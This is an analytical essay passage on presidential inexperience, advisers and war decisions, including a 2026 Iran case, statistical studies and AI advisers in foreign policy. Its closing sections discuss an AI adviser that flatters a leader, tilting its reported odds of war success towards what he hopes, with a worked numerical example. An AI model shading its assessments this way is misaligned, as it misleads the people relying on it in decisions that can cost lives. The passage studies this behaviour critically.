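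Lyndon Johnson is a more serious problem because his mistake was much larger. In a book that Pfiffner summarizes, John Burke, Fred Greenstein and colleagues compared Eisenhower's 1954 decision against sending ground troops to Vietnam with Johnson's 1965 decision to escalate the American war there. Eisenhower brought together the people responsible, who held different views, and listened to them debate. Some disagreement survived under Johnson, but he narrowed his options and discouraged argument. According to a memorandum by John McCone, his CIA director, Johnson wanted "no more divisions of opinion" and thought that anyone who didn't conform to policy should go.

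Whether this counts against Saunders depends on whether Johnson is classified as experienced. He had spent nearly 25 years in Congress, sat on the naval and armed services committees, led the Senate and been vice president. On paper he was far better prepared than George W. Bush. Few people thought foreign policy was his strength, and a defender of Saunders could argue that he lacked real expertise. But her measure is attractive because scholars can apply it before they know how a war turned out, and they lose that advantage if they classify Johnson as inexperienced because of Vietnam.

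Johnson's failure also doesn't fit her argument well. He discouraged his advisers from disagreeing, whereas her argument is about advisers taking over decisions that a president can't follow. He may not have had a large risk gap either, since in a recorded telephone call in May 1964 he told his national security adviser that he didn't think Vietnam was worth fighting for. He seems to have expected trouble and gone to war anyway, which is a different problem from being unable to judge a plan, and knowing more about war might not have helped him.

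The comparison with Eisenhower still fits the view that the more experienced president handled advice better, but it doesn't separate the effect of experience from other influences. Haney reports that Burke and Greenstein also found effects of personal style and the political climate. Eisenhower was an organizer as well as a general, and he wrote that organization could not turn a dunce into a successful leader but did reduce the chance of failure.

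Barack Obama's 2011 decision to order the raid that killed Osama bin Laden fits poorly with Saunders's expectation that an inexperienced president will defer to a respected dissenter or exclude him. Obama listened to Robert Gates's explicit objection, ordered the raid anyway and suffered no consequences for it. The journalist John Dickerson writes in *He Alone Did it* that Gates had more national-security experience than anyone else in the room. But this was a single secret operation, it succeeded, and Obama had by then been president for more than two years.

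### The decision to attack Iran in 2026

Donald Trump first took office in 2017 with no government experience and, according to Saunders's *Is Trump a Normal Foreign-Policy President?* (2018), little knowledge of foreign policy. Saunders thought his first year had shown why advisers can't substitute for an experienced leader. However, in Good Authority's *Trump might start a war with Iran. Can anyone stop him?* (2026), she credits internal resistance, led by Defense Secretary James Mattis, with stopping a limited "bloody nose" strike on North Korea that the administration was reportedly considering in 2018. Experienced advisers can therefore make an inexperienced president's policy safer when their own biases run towards caution.

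She wrote that article to explain why nobody would restrain Trump this time. He had filled his second administration with loyalists, and she could not identify anyone cautious whom he would listen to. She wrote it on 23 February 2026, five days before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, so hindsight did not influence her judgment.

*Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026) is the fullest account of the decision. It is a New York Times report, carried by The Irish Times, that draws on anonymous interviews for a forthcoming book. On 11 February the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told Trump in the White House Situation Room that Iran was ripe for regime change. His team said that bombing could destroy Iran's missile programme within weeks and leave the regime too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes. Trump answered,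 "Sounds good to me."

American intelligence analysts examined these claims overnight and concluded that the United States could kill Iran's supreme leader and cripple its military, but that a popular uprising and a new secular government were unrealistic. The CIA director told Trump that the regime-change plans were "farcical". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that the Israelis habitually oversold their plans. Trump replied that regime change would be "their problem" and remained interested in the rest.

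Caine also warned that a long campaign would use up scarce missile interceptors and that securing the strait would be extremely difficult. Trump assumed Iran would give in before it closed the strait. One person familiar with their talks said Trump confused tactical with strategic advice. Caine might warn that one part of the operation would be difficult and then mention that the country had plenty of cheap precision bombs, and Trump seemed to think the second remark cancelled out the first. A leader who knew military affairs well would be less likely to make that kind of mistake.

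At the last meeting, on 26 February, Trump asked everyone for an opinion.

| Adviser | What he or she told Trump |
|---|---|
| JD Vance, vice president | It was a bad idea, but he would support it |
| Susie Wiles, chief of staff | He should proceed if he felt national security required it |
| John Ratcliffe, CIA director | No opinion on attacking; killing the supreme leader was probably feasible |
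| David Warrington, White House counsel | It was legal; when pressed, that the United States should join if Israel would attack anyway |
| Steven Cheung, communications director | Voters had not wanted another war, but whatever he decided would be right |
| Karoline Leavitt, press secretary | The decision was his |
| Pete Hegseth, defence secretary | They would have to deal with Iran eventually, so they might as well do it now |
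| Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs | No opinion; he set out the risks and the drain on munitions |
| Marco Rubio, secretary of state and national security adviser | Don't attack to change the regime; destroying the missile programme was achievable |

The planning group left out Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, and the treasury and energy secretaries, who would have to manage a disruption of oil supplies. Gabbard does seem to have briefed Trump at some point. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *The Warnings That Came Before the Iran War* (2026), she told him that Iran would rush to close the strait and that killing the supreme leader would probably bring a more hard-line regime to power. Dickerson writes that by late August both predictions had come true, and that a war Trump had promised would end within six weeks had lasted six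 months.

Observers disagree about what failed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) blames a hollowed-out bureaucracy and highly personal decision-making. Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* argues that the intelligence agencies did their job and the president went to war anyway. Dickerson goes further and writes that Trump's advisers agreed with one another and he did the opposite of what they told him. That overstates their opposition, since only Vance called the war a bad idea at the final meeting, and Hegseth favoured it.

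The first two views are compatible, because a government can estimate a risk correctly and still do little to reduce it. Ynet's *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026) reports CNN's finding that Trump had cut the National Security Council staff from about 200 to less than half that. Officials told CNN that a larger staff could have coordinated with the Gulf states and prepared better for Iran's response. In Good Authority's *Trump and Rubio dismantled U.S. diplomacy. It’s making the Iran War harder* (2026), Saunders compares the preparations with those for the two Iraq wars. The elder Bush built a broad coalition and his son worked hard to win backing from Congress and the United Nations, but Trump apparently didn't warn the Gulf states that host American bases. The United States had no ambassador in Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates as of October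 2025.

Some of this, such as the narrow circle and the weak grasp of what Caine was saying, resembles what Saunders expects under an inexperienced president. But power did not pass to the advisers. In an interview published as The New Republic's *Transcript*, Saunders said that they were failing to restrain Trump more than pushing him towards war. They also did not hide the main risks from him. His risk gap seems to have been large, and it came mostly from discounting what he heard.

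It is also unclear whether Trump was still inexperienced. Saunders's definition of experience includes knowledge that a leader gains in office, and her argument about the 2007 surge depends on this. By February 2026 Trump had been president for just over five years, compared with about two for Bush when he invaded Iraq and six when he ordered the surge. But if experience transfers as poorly between subjects as Saunders argues, years spent on tariffs and domestic politics would have taught Trump little about a war in the Gulf.

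Trump's earlier experience with force may even have misled him. Bush went into the surge debate after years of failure, whereas Trump had seen a weak Iranian response to American bombing in June 2025 and a raid in January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president without any American deaths. The Nightly's *All the President's men*, an earlier New York Times reconstruction, reports that the Venezuelan operation increased his confidence. When the commentator Tucker Carlson asked him how he knew a war with Iran would turn out all right, Trump replied, "Because it always is."

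The record is too thin to classify the case. Nearly all of it comes from anonymous officials who spoke after the war had begun to go wrong, and Saunders observed that they were rushing to tell reporters the war hadn't been their idea. Gabbard, speaking on the record, declined in March to tell senators whether she had warned Trump about the strait (Tucker, Klepper and Groves, 2026, *Tulsi Gabbard won’t say whether she warned Trump*). Trump's advisers are hard to classify too, since Rubio had spent fourteen years in the Senate while Steve Witkoff, who negotiated with Iran, was a property developer. The war partly fits Saunders's argument if Trump counts as inexperienced, but it counts against her argument if five years in office made him experienced.

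## Statistical and experimental evidence on experience and advisers

Researchers need records of many decisions, including routine ones, to tell how often advisers change what a president does and whether they have more influence over an inexperienced one. Studies of a few famous wars can't show this. For *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2023), the political scientists Tyler Jost, Joshua Kertzer, Eric Min and Robert Schub assembled records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, covering every president from Truman to Reagan.

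### How hawkish advisers affect decisions

Of these records, 791 come from the National Security Council. The other 1,894 describe informal meetings and come from the State Department's published collection of diplomatic documents. Jost and colleagues divided all the records into 104,504 uninterrupted remarks by 1,134 people, from presidents to mid-level officials.

Jost and colleagues then had to estimate how hawkish each of the 1,134 speakers was without using what he said or decided in the meetings, because that would have been circular. They used a 1976 survey of Americans prominent in foreign policy, which had 2,119 responses and included questions on whether to contain communism by force and whether the American effort in Vietnam had been too limited. They fitted a statistical model of how the answers varied with a respondent's party, sex, birth decade, education, and military, combat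 and diplomatic service. They then applied the model to the speakers' biographies, adjusting for party because Democrats had been the more hawkish party in the early Cold War.

Each score is therefore a guess based on a person's biography. Two Republican lawyers with the same age and war record would get the same score even if one wanted to bomb North Vietnam and the other didn't. Such errors usually make a real effect harder to detect rather than create a false one, so they are not a strong reason to doubt a positive finding.

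Research assistants searched the records for decisions that the president approved and that could have had a visible effect on policy. Requests for further study didn't count. They coded decisions involving actions such as threats, sanctions or attacks as conflictual, and those involving actions such as agreements or aid as cooperative. Sending arms to the Chinese Nationalists counted as cooperation with them and as conflict with the Chinese Communists. The main analysis uses 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual. Each decision counts once, so a diplomatic protest has the same weight as an air strike.

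In a random sample of 258 meetings, about a third of the president's remarks asked for information, ideas or recommendations, and 64 per cent of the meetings included some debate. In another sample, of 425 meetings, advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely than those at the 20th to recommend using force or otherwise confronting an adversary.

Presidents made more conflictual decisions when hawkish advisers spoke more. Jost and colleagues averaged the advisers' hawkishness in each meeting, giving more weight to those who spoke more. Moving from the lowest average in the data to the highest more than tripled the expected number of conflictual decisions. Few presidents would replace the most dovish group with the most hawkish one, so an ordinary change of staff should have a much smaller effect.

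The association with advisers' hawkishness is not just a result of hawkish presidents choosing hawkish advisers. It held when Jost and colleagues controlled for the president's own estimated hawkishness and, in other models, when they compared only meetings under the same president. Advisers' hawkishness also varied at least five times as much within administrations as between them. The models also controlled for the topics discussed, recent military challenges to the United States, and how many people attended from the main departments. Schub had separately found evidence against the old view that an adviser's department determines what he wants in a crisis.

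The president's own hawkishness had no positive association with conflictual decisions, even when Jost and colleagues replaced their estimates with ratings of six presidents by 14 political scientists and historians. But eight presidents are too few to conclude that a president's views don't matter, because one unusual president, such as Richard Nixon, a hawk who opened relations with communist China, can change the result.

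None of these controls fully solves the problem that leaders choose whom to listen to. *Foreign Policy Appointments*, a study of defence and foreign ministers in many countries, found that leaders from dovish parties were more than twice as likely as leaders from hawkish parties to appoint ministers from another party or no party. A president who has already decided to be tough might also let hawks talk longer. Jost and colleagues partly addressed this problem by analysing whole months instead of meetings, and found that the United States was more often involved in military disputes when its senior security officials were more hawkish.

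Jost and colleagues' results for crises are the most relevant to decisions about war. About a third of the meetings took place during international crises. In the model that counts conflictual decisions, the coefficient for advisers' hawkishness, which measures the strength of the association, is 4.8 outside crises and 0.6 during them. When the model compares meetings under the same president, the figures are 4.4 and 1.1. In models that subtract cooperative decisions from conflictual ones, crises make almost no difference. Jost and colleagues consider this weak evidence that advisers matter less in crises. Hawkish advisers may still have most of their effect on everyday policy and little on whether to fight.

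### Do advisers matter more under inexperienced presidents?

Jost and colleagues also tested one implication of Saunders's argument. If inexperienced presidents leave more to their advisers, a hawkish team should push policy further towards conflict under an inexperienced president than under an experienced one. For each meeting, they took the president's years in military, diplomatic and intelligence posts and subtracted the average for the advisers present. They then checked whether the effect of advisers' hawkishness changed with this gap.

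Hawkish advisers' influence did not change significantly with the president's experience in any of six models, each using 2,543 meetings. All six estimates leaned slightly towards more influence under experienced presidents, rather than less.

However, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out the effect Saunders would expect. In a typical model, the coefficient for advisers' hawkishness is 0.16 when the gap in experience is average. It rises by 0.03 when the president's experience relative to his advisers' increases by one standard deviation, with a standard error of 0.06. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that change runs from about −0.08 to +0.15. If the true change were at the bottom of that range, the influence of advisers' hawkishness would be half as large under a president with one standard deviation more relative experience.

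The meetings are also spread very unevenly across presidents.

| President | Meetings | Decisions about adversaries | Of these, conflictual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truman | 215 | 102 | 88 |
| Eisenhower | 889 | 417 | 329 |
| Kennedy | 250 | 124 | 100 |
| Johnson | 509 | 91 | 65 |
| Nixon | 453 | 75 | 43 |
| Ford | 238 | 56 | 20 |
| Carter | 48 | 22 | 12 |
| Reagan | 83 | 63 | 45 |

Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan, two clear examples of presidents new to foreign policy, account for only 5 per cent of the meetings, largely because many of their records are still classified. The political scientist Thomas Preston thought both delegated more to their advisers because they were inexperienced, so the missing records are the ones most likely to show what Saunders predicts. Eisenhower accounts for a third of the meetings and 44 per cent of the decisions. He also scores far above the others on years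 of service because he had been a soldier for most of his adult life. The result therefore depends heavily on how he ran his meetings.

Years of service are also a rough measure of knowledge, because the count excludes Lyndon Johnson's time on congressional military committees and Nixon's eight years as vice president.

Even a precise result would have tested only part of Saunders's argument, because it would have shown who influenced the direction of policy. She wants to explain how well a government judges and reduces the risks of its actions, and Jost and colleagues acknowledge this difference. In their data, an invasion would count as one conflictual decision whether or not anyone had planned the occupation. George W. Bush's question about whether a humanitarian army would follow the troops into Iraq would probably count as a president seeking advice. The result is therefore some evidence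 against the claim that inexperience gives advisers more power, at least during the Cold War, but the claim about the risk gap remains untested. Researchers could test it with the same records by noting whether a president's questions exposed something missing from a plan and whether his advisers then fixed it.

Saunders has also argued that presidents with a dovish reputation have political reasons to pay most attention to their hawkish advisers, and hawkish presidents to their dovish ones. Jost and colleagues found no evidence that advisers' influence depended on how hawkish the president was or on his party. Their test is indirect, because her argument concerns a president's public reputation, and his biography is a poor guide to that.

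The records stop before both wars against Iraq. *Introducing the United States Secretary of State (USSOS) Speech Dataset* (2026) offers data on advisers whom political scientists have mostly overlooked, but it covers only public speeches. A secretary of state may argue in public for something he or she doubted in private, as Powell did in his 2003 presentation to the Security Council.

### Leaders' backgrounds and conflict

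Other researchers study whether leaders with certain backgrounds get into more conflicts, without examining their meetings with advisers. In *Does Experience Matter?*, Potter (2007) found that the United States became less likely to be in an international crisis the longer an administration had been in office. He took this as evidence against the ideas that presidents provoke crises to win re-election and that new presidents face few foreign crises at first.

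Time in office can teach a president about foreign policy, as it may have taught George W. Bush before the surge, but other things change too. Potter noted that new American administrations must wait for the Senate to confirm appointees, and that no other democratic great power replaces so many foreign-policy officials so often. He partly blamed such unsettled arrangements for the Bay of Pigs. Foreign governments also need time to learn how to deal with a new president. Any of these could explain why crises become less frequent the longer a president serves, even if the president has learned nothing. Potter did not find the same pattern in Britain or Israel, which suggests that something about American government accounts for at least part of it.

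The result also depends on what counts as conflict. Worldwide studies had found that a leader's age affected the likelihood of a militarized dispute, but experience did not. In an earlier version, *Leadership Experience and American Foreign Policy Crises* (2007), Potter attributed the disagreement to those studies' use of militarized disputes, which include many minor confrontations, rather than crises.

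*The Sources of Presidential Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Calin and Prins, 2015) looked at what 16 presidents had done before taking office. Each of its 9,618 observations pairs one of these presidents with another country in a given year between 1918 and 2001. Presidents who had held an executive post, such as governor, cabinet secretary or vice president, were 58 per cent less likely to get into a militarized dispute.

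The effect is large, but only two of the 16 presidents, Eisenhower and Kennedy, lacked this experience. They governed from 1953 to 1963, so the comparison is largely between that decade of the Cold War and all the other years. The measure also nearly reverses Saunders's. Eisenhower counts as inexperienced despite his military career, and George W. Bush counts as experienced because he had governed Texas. Calin and Prins also found a more complicated pattern for time in office than Potter did. In one of their models, more years in office went with more disputes for presidents younger than about 57 and fewer for older ones.

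In a 2014 study, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam examined military service among leaders worldwide. Leaders started disputes in 2,175 of the 11,525 leader-years (one leader in one year) in their dispute data, and wars in 114 of the 11,807 leader-years in their war data. Leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were more likely to start both disputes and wars, but those who had seen combat were not.

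Horowitz and Stam think that military service affects how willing leaders are to use force, and that combat makes them more cautious. This claim is about leaders' attitudes, not their knowledge. A conscript who spent two years in a supply depot counts as having served, though he may have learned nothing about governing an occupied country, and a career diplomat may count as having no military experience.

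When Jost and colleagues repeated the analysis for American presidents alone, the pattern did not hold. Service without combat had no clear association with starting disputes and a negative association with starting wars. The estimate for wars is hardly usable because the data include only five wars started by the United States. The estimated odds of starting a war are about a billion times lower for presidents who served without combat, even though George W. Bush, one of those presidents, started a war.

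The two Bushes show how little these measures have in common.

| Source | What it measures | George H. W. Bush, January 1991 | George W. Bush, March 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potter | Time in office | Two years | Just over two years |
| Calin and Prins | Executive posts before the presidency | Federal | State |
| Horowitz and Stam | Military service | With combat | Without combat |
| Saunders | Knowledge of foreign and security affairs | Very high | Very low |

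Unlike Potter's measure, Horowitz and Stam's distinguishes the two presidents, and it suggests a rival explanation of their wars. The father, a navy pilot whom the Japanese shot down in 1944, may have been more cautious because he had been in combat. That could help explain why he stopped the ground war after four days. It is less helpful in explaining the 2003 war, since being willing to fight doesn't explain neglecting the aftermath.

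These studies also predict whether a conflict will occur, not how well a government understood it. George H. W. Bush's decision to fight in 1991 counts as conflict in such data, even if he judged the risks well. If an inexperienced president stays out of a war because nobody has told him how dangerous a threat is, he would count as peaceful.

### When experience helps and when it hurts

Research on individuals comes closer to what Saunders means by experience, and its findings are mixed. The review by Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor that she cites found that experienced elites behave more strategically and more cooperatively. They are better at repeated games, pay more attention to what other players are likely to do, and use rules of thumb more effectively. They also seem less swayed by whether someone presents a choice as a gain or a loss. That should help a president whose advisers influence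 him partly by how they frame his options.

In a 2017 study of a bargaining game, Brian Rathbun, Joshua Kertzer and Mark Paradis found that self-interested players who were inclined to think hard acted strategically from the first round, while the others caught up only after several rounds. Practice at a particular game can therefore make up for some differences between people.

The main evidence on the other side is Tetlock's finding that experts judge many political questions no better than novices. The experts he studied also tended to be too attached to their own judgments. Dominic Johnson and James Fowler describe overconfidence as overestimating one's own abilities or underestimating the opponent, the difficulty of the task or the risks. They think it can usefully motivate people but can also lead to costly wars. Yet Tetlock accepts that people need a base of knowledge, and the Good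 Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament he helped run, found that political knowledge was an important predictor of accuracy.

Experience could make planners both better at noticing mistakes and less careful in looking for them, and accountability could determine which effect is larger. In a hypothetical example, a war plan contains ten serious mistakes. An experienced planner notices 80 per cent of the mistakes in what he checks, and a novice notices half. If nobody knowledgeable will read the plan, the experienced planner is confident enough to check only half of it and finds four mistakes, while the nervous novice checks all of it and finds five. If a well-informed president will read the plan, the experienced planner checks all of it and finds eight.

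Saunders reconciles the evidence by arguing, in essence, that experienced advisers are valuable to a president who can hold them to account and dangerous to one who can't. This is plausible, because accountability reduces overconfidence under some conditions, but she infers it from separate research on experience and on accountability.

Saunders's argument accounts better for how an experienced president restrains his advisers than for who restrains the president. His own experience can make him overconfident, and most of the voters he answers to know little about foreign policy. Congress could be a better-informed audience, but Saunders suggests that its members' declining foreign-policy experience may have weakened its oversight of the national security agencies.

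### The experiment that Saunders proposed

At the end of *No Substitute for Experience*, Saunders suggests studying the balance of experience in a laboratory. Groups would play a game for many rounds, until their members knew it well, and some groups would have a leader with a reputation for expertise in it. She asks whether those groups would use more of the available information, criticise their own ideas in advance and keep risks under better control.

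A researcher could assign leaders of equal skill to equally practised teams, describing the leader as an expert to half the teams and as a beginner to the rest. If all the leaders followed the same script, any difference between the two groups would come from what the teams expected, which would isolate implicit monitoring. Adding leaders who actually differed in skill would show how much direct monitoring contributes.

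A game would also let researchers measure the risk gap, because they would set the true odds, which nobody knows for a real war.

The results could easily contradict Saunders. A team that believes its leader is an expert might check less because it assumes he will catch any mistakes, or its members might be too intimidated to disagree. The experiment would also need many people, because each team provides only one result. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, a researcher would need about 64 teams of each of the two kinds, or 640 advisers if each team had five.

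Related experiments have varied other factors. Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013) studied how a team leader's formal authority and feeling of power, rather than expertise, affect communication, learning and performance. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants playing city managers receive forecasts from AI systems or a human expert, so the experiment varies the source of the advice but not the manager's reputation. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) reports that AI advice helped novices play the strategy game Diplomacy. That finding concerns the player's own skill rather than how a team prepares for a leader.

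A leader's reputation in a laboratory is also much weaker than a president's. Participants would have known their leader for perhaps an hour and would have no department to defend or career to lose. Retired officers and diplomats would make more realistic advisers than students, but it would be hard to recruit 640 of them.

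## What AI advice does for a leader with little experience

Before the 2003 invasion, General Franks told George W. Bush that "lord mayors" would run Iraq's cities, and Bush seemed satisfied. A president today could type that answer into an AI system and ask what it left out. Within a minute he might know to ask who would appoint the mayors and which police would obey them. An AI adviser is an AI system that a leader or his staff consults on whether and how to use force, as distinct from one that selects targets. Experience helps other leaders check the advice they receive, and an AI adviser could give a novice some of that ability, though he would also have to decide whether to believe the AI.

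### Questions a novice would not have thought of

An inexperienced president's main difficulty in a briefing is noticing what is missing. An AI adviser can explain the background beforehand, suggest questions and look for weak points in the plan. He can consult it in private, without showing his defence secretary how little he knows.

Page (2026) argues in *Power to the laypeople!* that experts in general have "intellectual market power" when their audience can't easily check what they say, and that AI will reduce this power by making their claims easy to check. His example is Didier Raoult, a French scientist who promoted the drug hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19 based on very poor studies, one of which had no control group. Few laypeople could argue with him in 2020, but today anyone can ask a chatbot about the drug and get a clear answer.

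An AI can easily give that answer now because researchers have since settled the question. In March 2020 it would have had little evidence. A president considering a war usually faces the same problem, since much of the evidence is secret and the event he wants to know about hasn't happened yet.

Alex de Waal, a specialist on conflict in Africa, ran a test closer to a war decision in the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* He asked Claude, an AI made by Anthropic, to write a memo from the national security adviser to the president on joining Israel in an attack on Iran. He limited it to public material from 26 February 2026 or earlier, two days before the attack. Claude took about four minutes. It predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting for the military situation to become clear. It also warned that American and Israeli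 target lists would differ, and that the two governments had to settle whose list to follow before the operation began. A president with no military background might not have thought to ask whose list to follow, but after reading the memo he could have put the question to his generals.

De Waal wrote his prompt after the war had started, and it mentioned killing the supreme leader and Iranian retaliation. He checked that Claude's sources were all old enough, but later knowledge could still have affected the memo or his choice of question. Trump had also apparently heard the most important warnings from his own officials. An AI adviser is most useful to a leader whom nobody has warned, and may do little for one who has heard the warning and discounts it.

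An AI adviser could also lead human advisers to exaggerate less. In the earlier example, an adviser exaggerated unless the president would catch him at least a quarter of the time, and a novice president would catch only one exaggeration in ten. If an AI caught a fifth of the exaggerations the novice missed, together they would catch 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28 per cent, and the adviser would do better to tell the truth. Even a mediocre AI might therefore deter a good deal of exaggeration, as long as the human advisers know that the president uses it.

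AI advice might also help a president correct an adviser's recommendation. If his defence secretary prefers small armies, the president could ask the AI how many soldiers and police earlier occupations had needed for a population of a similar size. The answer would give him a rough idea of how much to adjust the secretary's recommendation for that preference.

### A second adviser whom the novice cannot judge

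Saunders likens an inexperienced president to a patient who can't judge his doctor's advice. An AI adviser gives such a president a second opinion. If the AI agrees with his human advisers, he may feel reassured even if both are wrong. If it disagrees, he still can't tell which is right. He may start to trust the AI instead of his advisers, which leaves him as dependent as before. De Waal mentions that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he worries most about a future in which people in authority, perhaps including a president, rely on AI so much that they can't make decisions without it.

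The AI in the example also deters exaggeration less if it raises false alarms. Suppose that it objects to one in ten honest estimates, and that the president, who can't tell a false alarm from a real one, then treats the adviser as a liar. With the earlier payoffs of 1 for approval and −3 for exposure, the adviser's average payoff is now −0.3 if he is honest. If he exaggerates, with a 28 per cent chance of exposure, it is −0.12, so he goes back to exaggerating. An experienced president could recognise many of the false alarms and would get more out of the same AI.

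An AI can't detect an untested assumption in a war plan it hasn't been shown. The people who choose its documents and word the question therefore influence the president's options, much as advisers always have. The Pentagon could run its plan through the same system before the briefing. Planners might then fix the faults it found, which would be a useful kind of implicit monitoring, or they might learn which faults it misses.

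Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, recommends looking up the sources a chatbot cites to see whether they support its answer, as one can with a human expert. This check doesn't require much knowledge of war. She warns that the answer may not have come from the sources cited, and that governments need to set aside resources for checking. She also thinks that the more powerful a person is, the more he needs people around him who hold him to account. A president therefore can't safely replace staff with an AI adviser, since he needs staff to check it and tell him when it was wrong.

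An AI adviser could make a novice leader less dependent on advisers if he learned about foreign policy by using it. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, found little sign of such learning about economics in a survey of about 4,000 Americans. Some talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. The AI generally recommended cutting back, and the conversation changed how people's expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending. But their uncertainty and their understanding of economic concepts stayed largely the same.

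A president who studied with an AI for months might learn much more than these people did in five minutes. Still, they changed what they did without becoming noticeably better at judging the advice, which is the danger for a novice president. Even after Rice's tutoring, George W. Bush asked little about the occupation of Iraq.

### Novices and veterans at Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power and try to capture more than half of the supply centres, the spaces that count for points. They negotiate, write their moves in secret and reveal them together, so they need allies but can't rely on them. Cicero, an AI from 2022, plays the game extremely well. Feng Gu and five colleagues turned it into an adviser called Pholus for the experiment they describe in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*.

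The researchers recruited veterans from online Diplomacy sites and tournaments, and novices from university board-game clubs who had never played Diplomacy and didn't know the rules. Forty-one players took part in twelve games, with two to five humans in each. On every turn, the researchers randomly assigned each player to get no advice, suggested messages to other players, suggested moves, or both. The AI adviser, Pholus, revised its advice each time the player sent a message.

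| | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 suggestions | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

The researchers measured success by how many supply centres a player gained or lost in a turn. Novices who received advice did as well as the veterans. In five games where novices got advice on both moves and messages, only one player was eliminated before the end, although three or four usually are. In the other four games, the novices finished with more supply centres than they started with. Players did slightly better with move advice alone and slightly worse with message advice alone.

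The novices moved away from Pholus's advice, on average, over the course of a turn. At the start, an average of 80 per cent of the moves they had in mind already matched the advice, and by the end this figure had fallen by 10 per cent. The researchers think players benefited from reading advice even when they didn't follow it. If so, an AI adviser could help a leader understand a problem better even when the leader rejects its recommendation.

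The veterans may have accepted so little advice because they could tell good suggestions from bad ones, or because they were overconfident. Cicero also played and won eight of the twelve games, so some of the moves that veterans rejected were probably better than their own. They had more reason to trust their own messages, since earlier research had found that people still communicated better than Cicero. In one game, a player about to lose Warsaw to Russia ignored Pholus's suggestions for deflecting Russia's complaints, asked Turkey for support instead, and kept the city.

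Pholus's advice also did not always fit the player's aims. It was close to what Cicero would have done in the same position, so a player who hoped for an alliance with a neighbour could receive advice to attack it. A novice is less likely than a veteran to notice that a strong move serves someone else's strategy. A president has much the same problem with a defence secretary who wants a smaller army.

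The experiment was small, and the advice changed from turn to turn, so the effects of one turn's advice carried into the next. Diplomacy also has fixed rules, a board that everyone can see and an agreed way to win, none of which an invasion has. Newer AI systems may well give better advice than Cicero, but they can't show a leader the enemy's forces as fully as the board shows them to a player.

### An AI that aims to be accurate and to please

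A defence secretary may exaggerate because he wants a war, but an AI adviser with no such aim might still mislead a president by telling him what he would like to hear. Egorov and Sonin (2026) model this problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* as an interaction between an AI and the person it advises. The AI has more information than the person about a fact that matters to him, and its objective combines accuracy with the person's welfare as he perceives it. The person has a prior belief about the fact and a preference about what is true.

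The second part of the objective rewards the AI for tilting its advice towards what the person would like to believe. Egorov and Sonin find that better-informed people receive more informative and less tilted advice. They also find that the distortion matters more when people's beliefs and preferences differ than when they coincide.

An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. The true chance that a war will succeed is 40 per cent, and the leader would like it to be 80. The AI knows both figures. Its report *m* minimises

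(*m* − 40)² + (*v* − 80)²,

where *v* is what the leader believes after hearing the report, an average of the report and his own earlier estimate. Leaders differ in that estimate and in how much weight they give the report.

| Leader | His own estimate | Weight he gives the AI's report | AI's report | What he then believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novice with no view of his own | None | All | 60% | 60% |
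| A well-informed leader | 40% | A quarter | 49% | 42% |
| A leader who has doubts but hopes for success | 40% | Half | 56% | 48% |
| A leader who already believes what he hopes | 80% | Half | 48% | 64% |

With the payoffs used earlier, war makes sense only above 50 per cent. The novice therefore goes to war and the well-informed leader doesn't. The well-informed leader hears a more accurate report because tilting it to flatter him would make it less accurate and do little to change what he believes.

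The last two rows reproduce the finding about beliefs and preferences. The AI has less reason to flatter a leader who already believes what he would like to believe, so he gets a more accurate report than a leader who doubts it. In *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?* (2026), Egorov says the real problem is people who are torn between what they think is right and what they would prefer, especially if they are also unsure of the truth. A president who wants a war but suspects it will go badly is in that position. In the example, however, the leader who is sure of success ends up further from the truth than the doubter, despite the more accurate report, because his own mistaken estimate still gets half the weight.

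According to Egorov and Sonin, people who underestimate the tilt mistake flattery for information. Those who expect it can subtract the predictable part, but they still learn less than they would from a neutral AI because the flattering AI's messages vary less with the facts. In the example, the novice would hear 55 per cent if the true chance were 30, and 65 per cent if it were 50. If he knew the formula, he could work out the true chance, but a random error of 5 points in the report would become an error of 10 points in his estimate. Egorov and Sonin add that the AI's communication can itself get worse when users are more sophisticated, so warning a president about flattery may not be enough.

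This is discouraging because the leaders who most need an explanation would get the least reliable one. Saunders expects much the same of human advisers, but because they fear that a knowledgeable leader will catch them out. In the example, knowledge instead protects the leader by making flattery pointless.

Egorov and Sonin built their model for people who ask AI about candidates and policies, not for war decisions. A president, unlike them, has secret intelligence, rival advisers and staff who could word his questions neutrally. An AI also can't tilt its advice towards a leader's hopes unless it has some idea of what they are, though it could often guess them from his question or from the news.

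They also offer a way to test a real AI that would suit decisions on war, where nobody knows the true odds. A researcher can vary what a user says he believes and, separately, what he says he prefers, then work out from the AI's answers how strongly it responds to the facts. A president's staff could run this test before he relied on the system.

### How far flattery changes decisions

Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis." A president can discount an ambitious aide's agreement but may not think to discount an AI's. Her warning applies if AI systems flatter people enough to affect their decisions, and if people give the answers more authority than they deserve.

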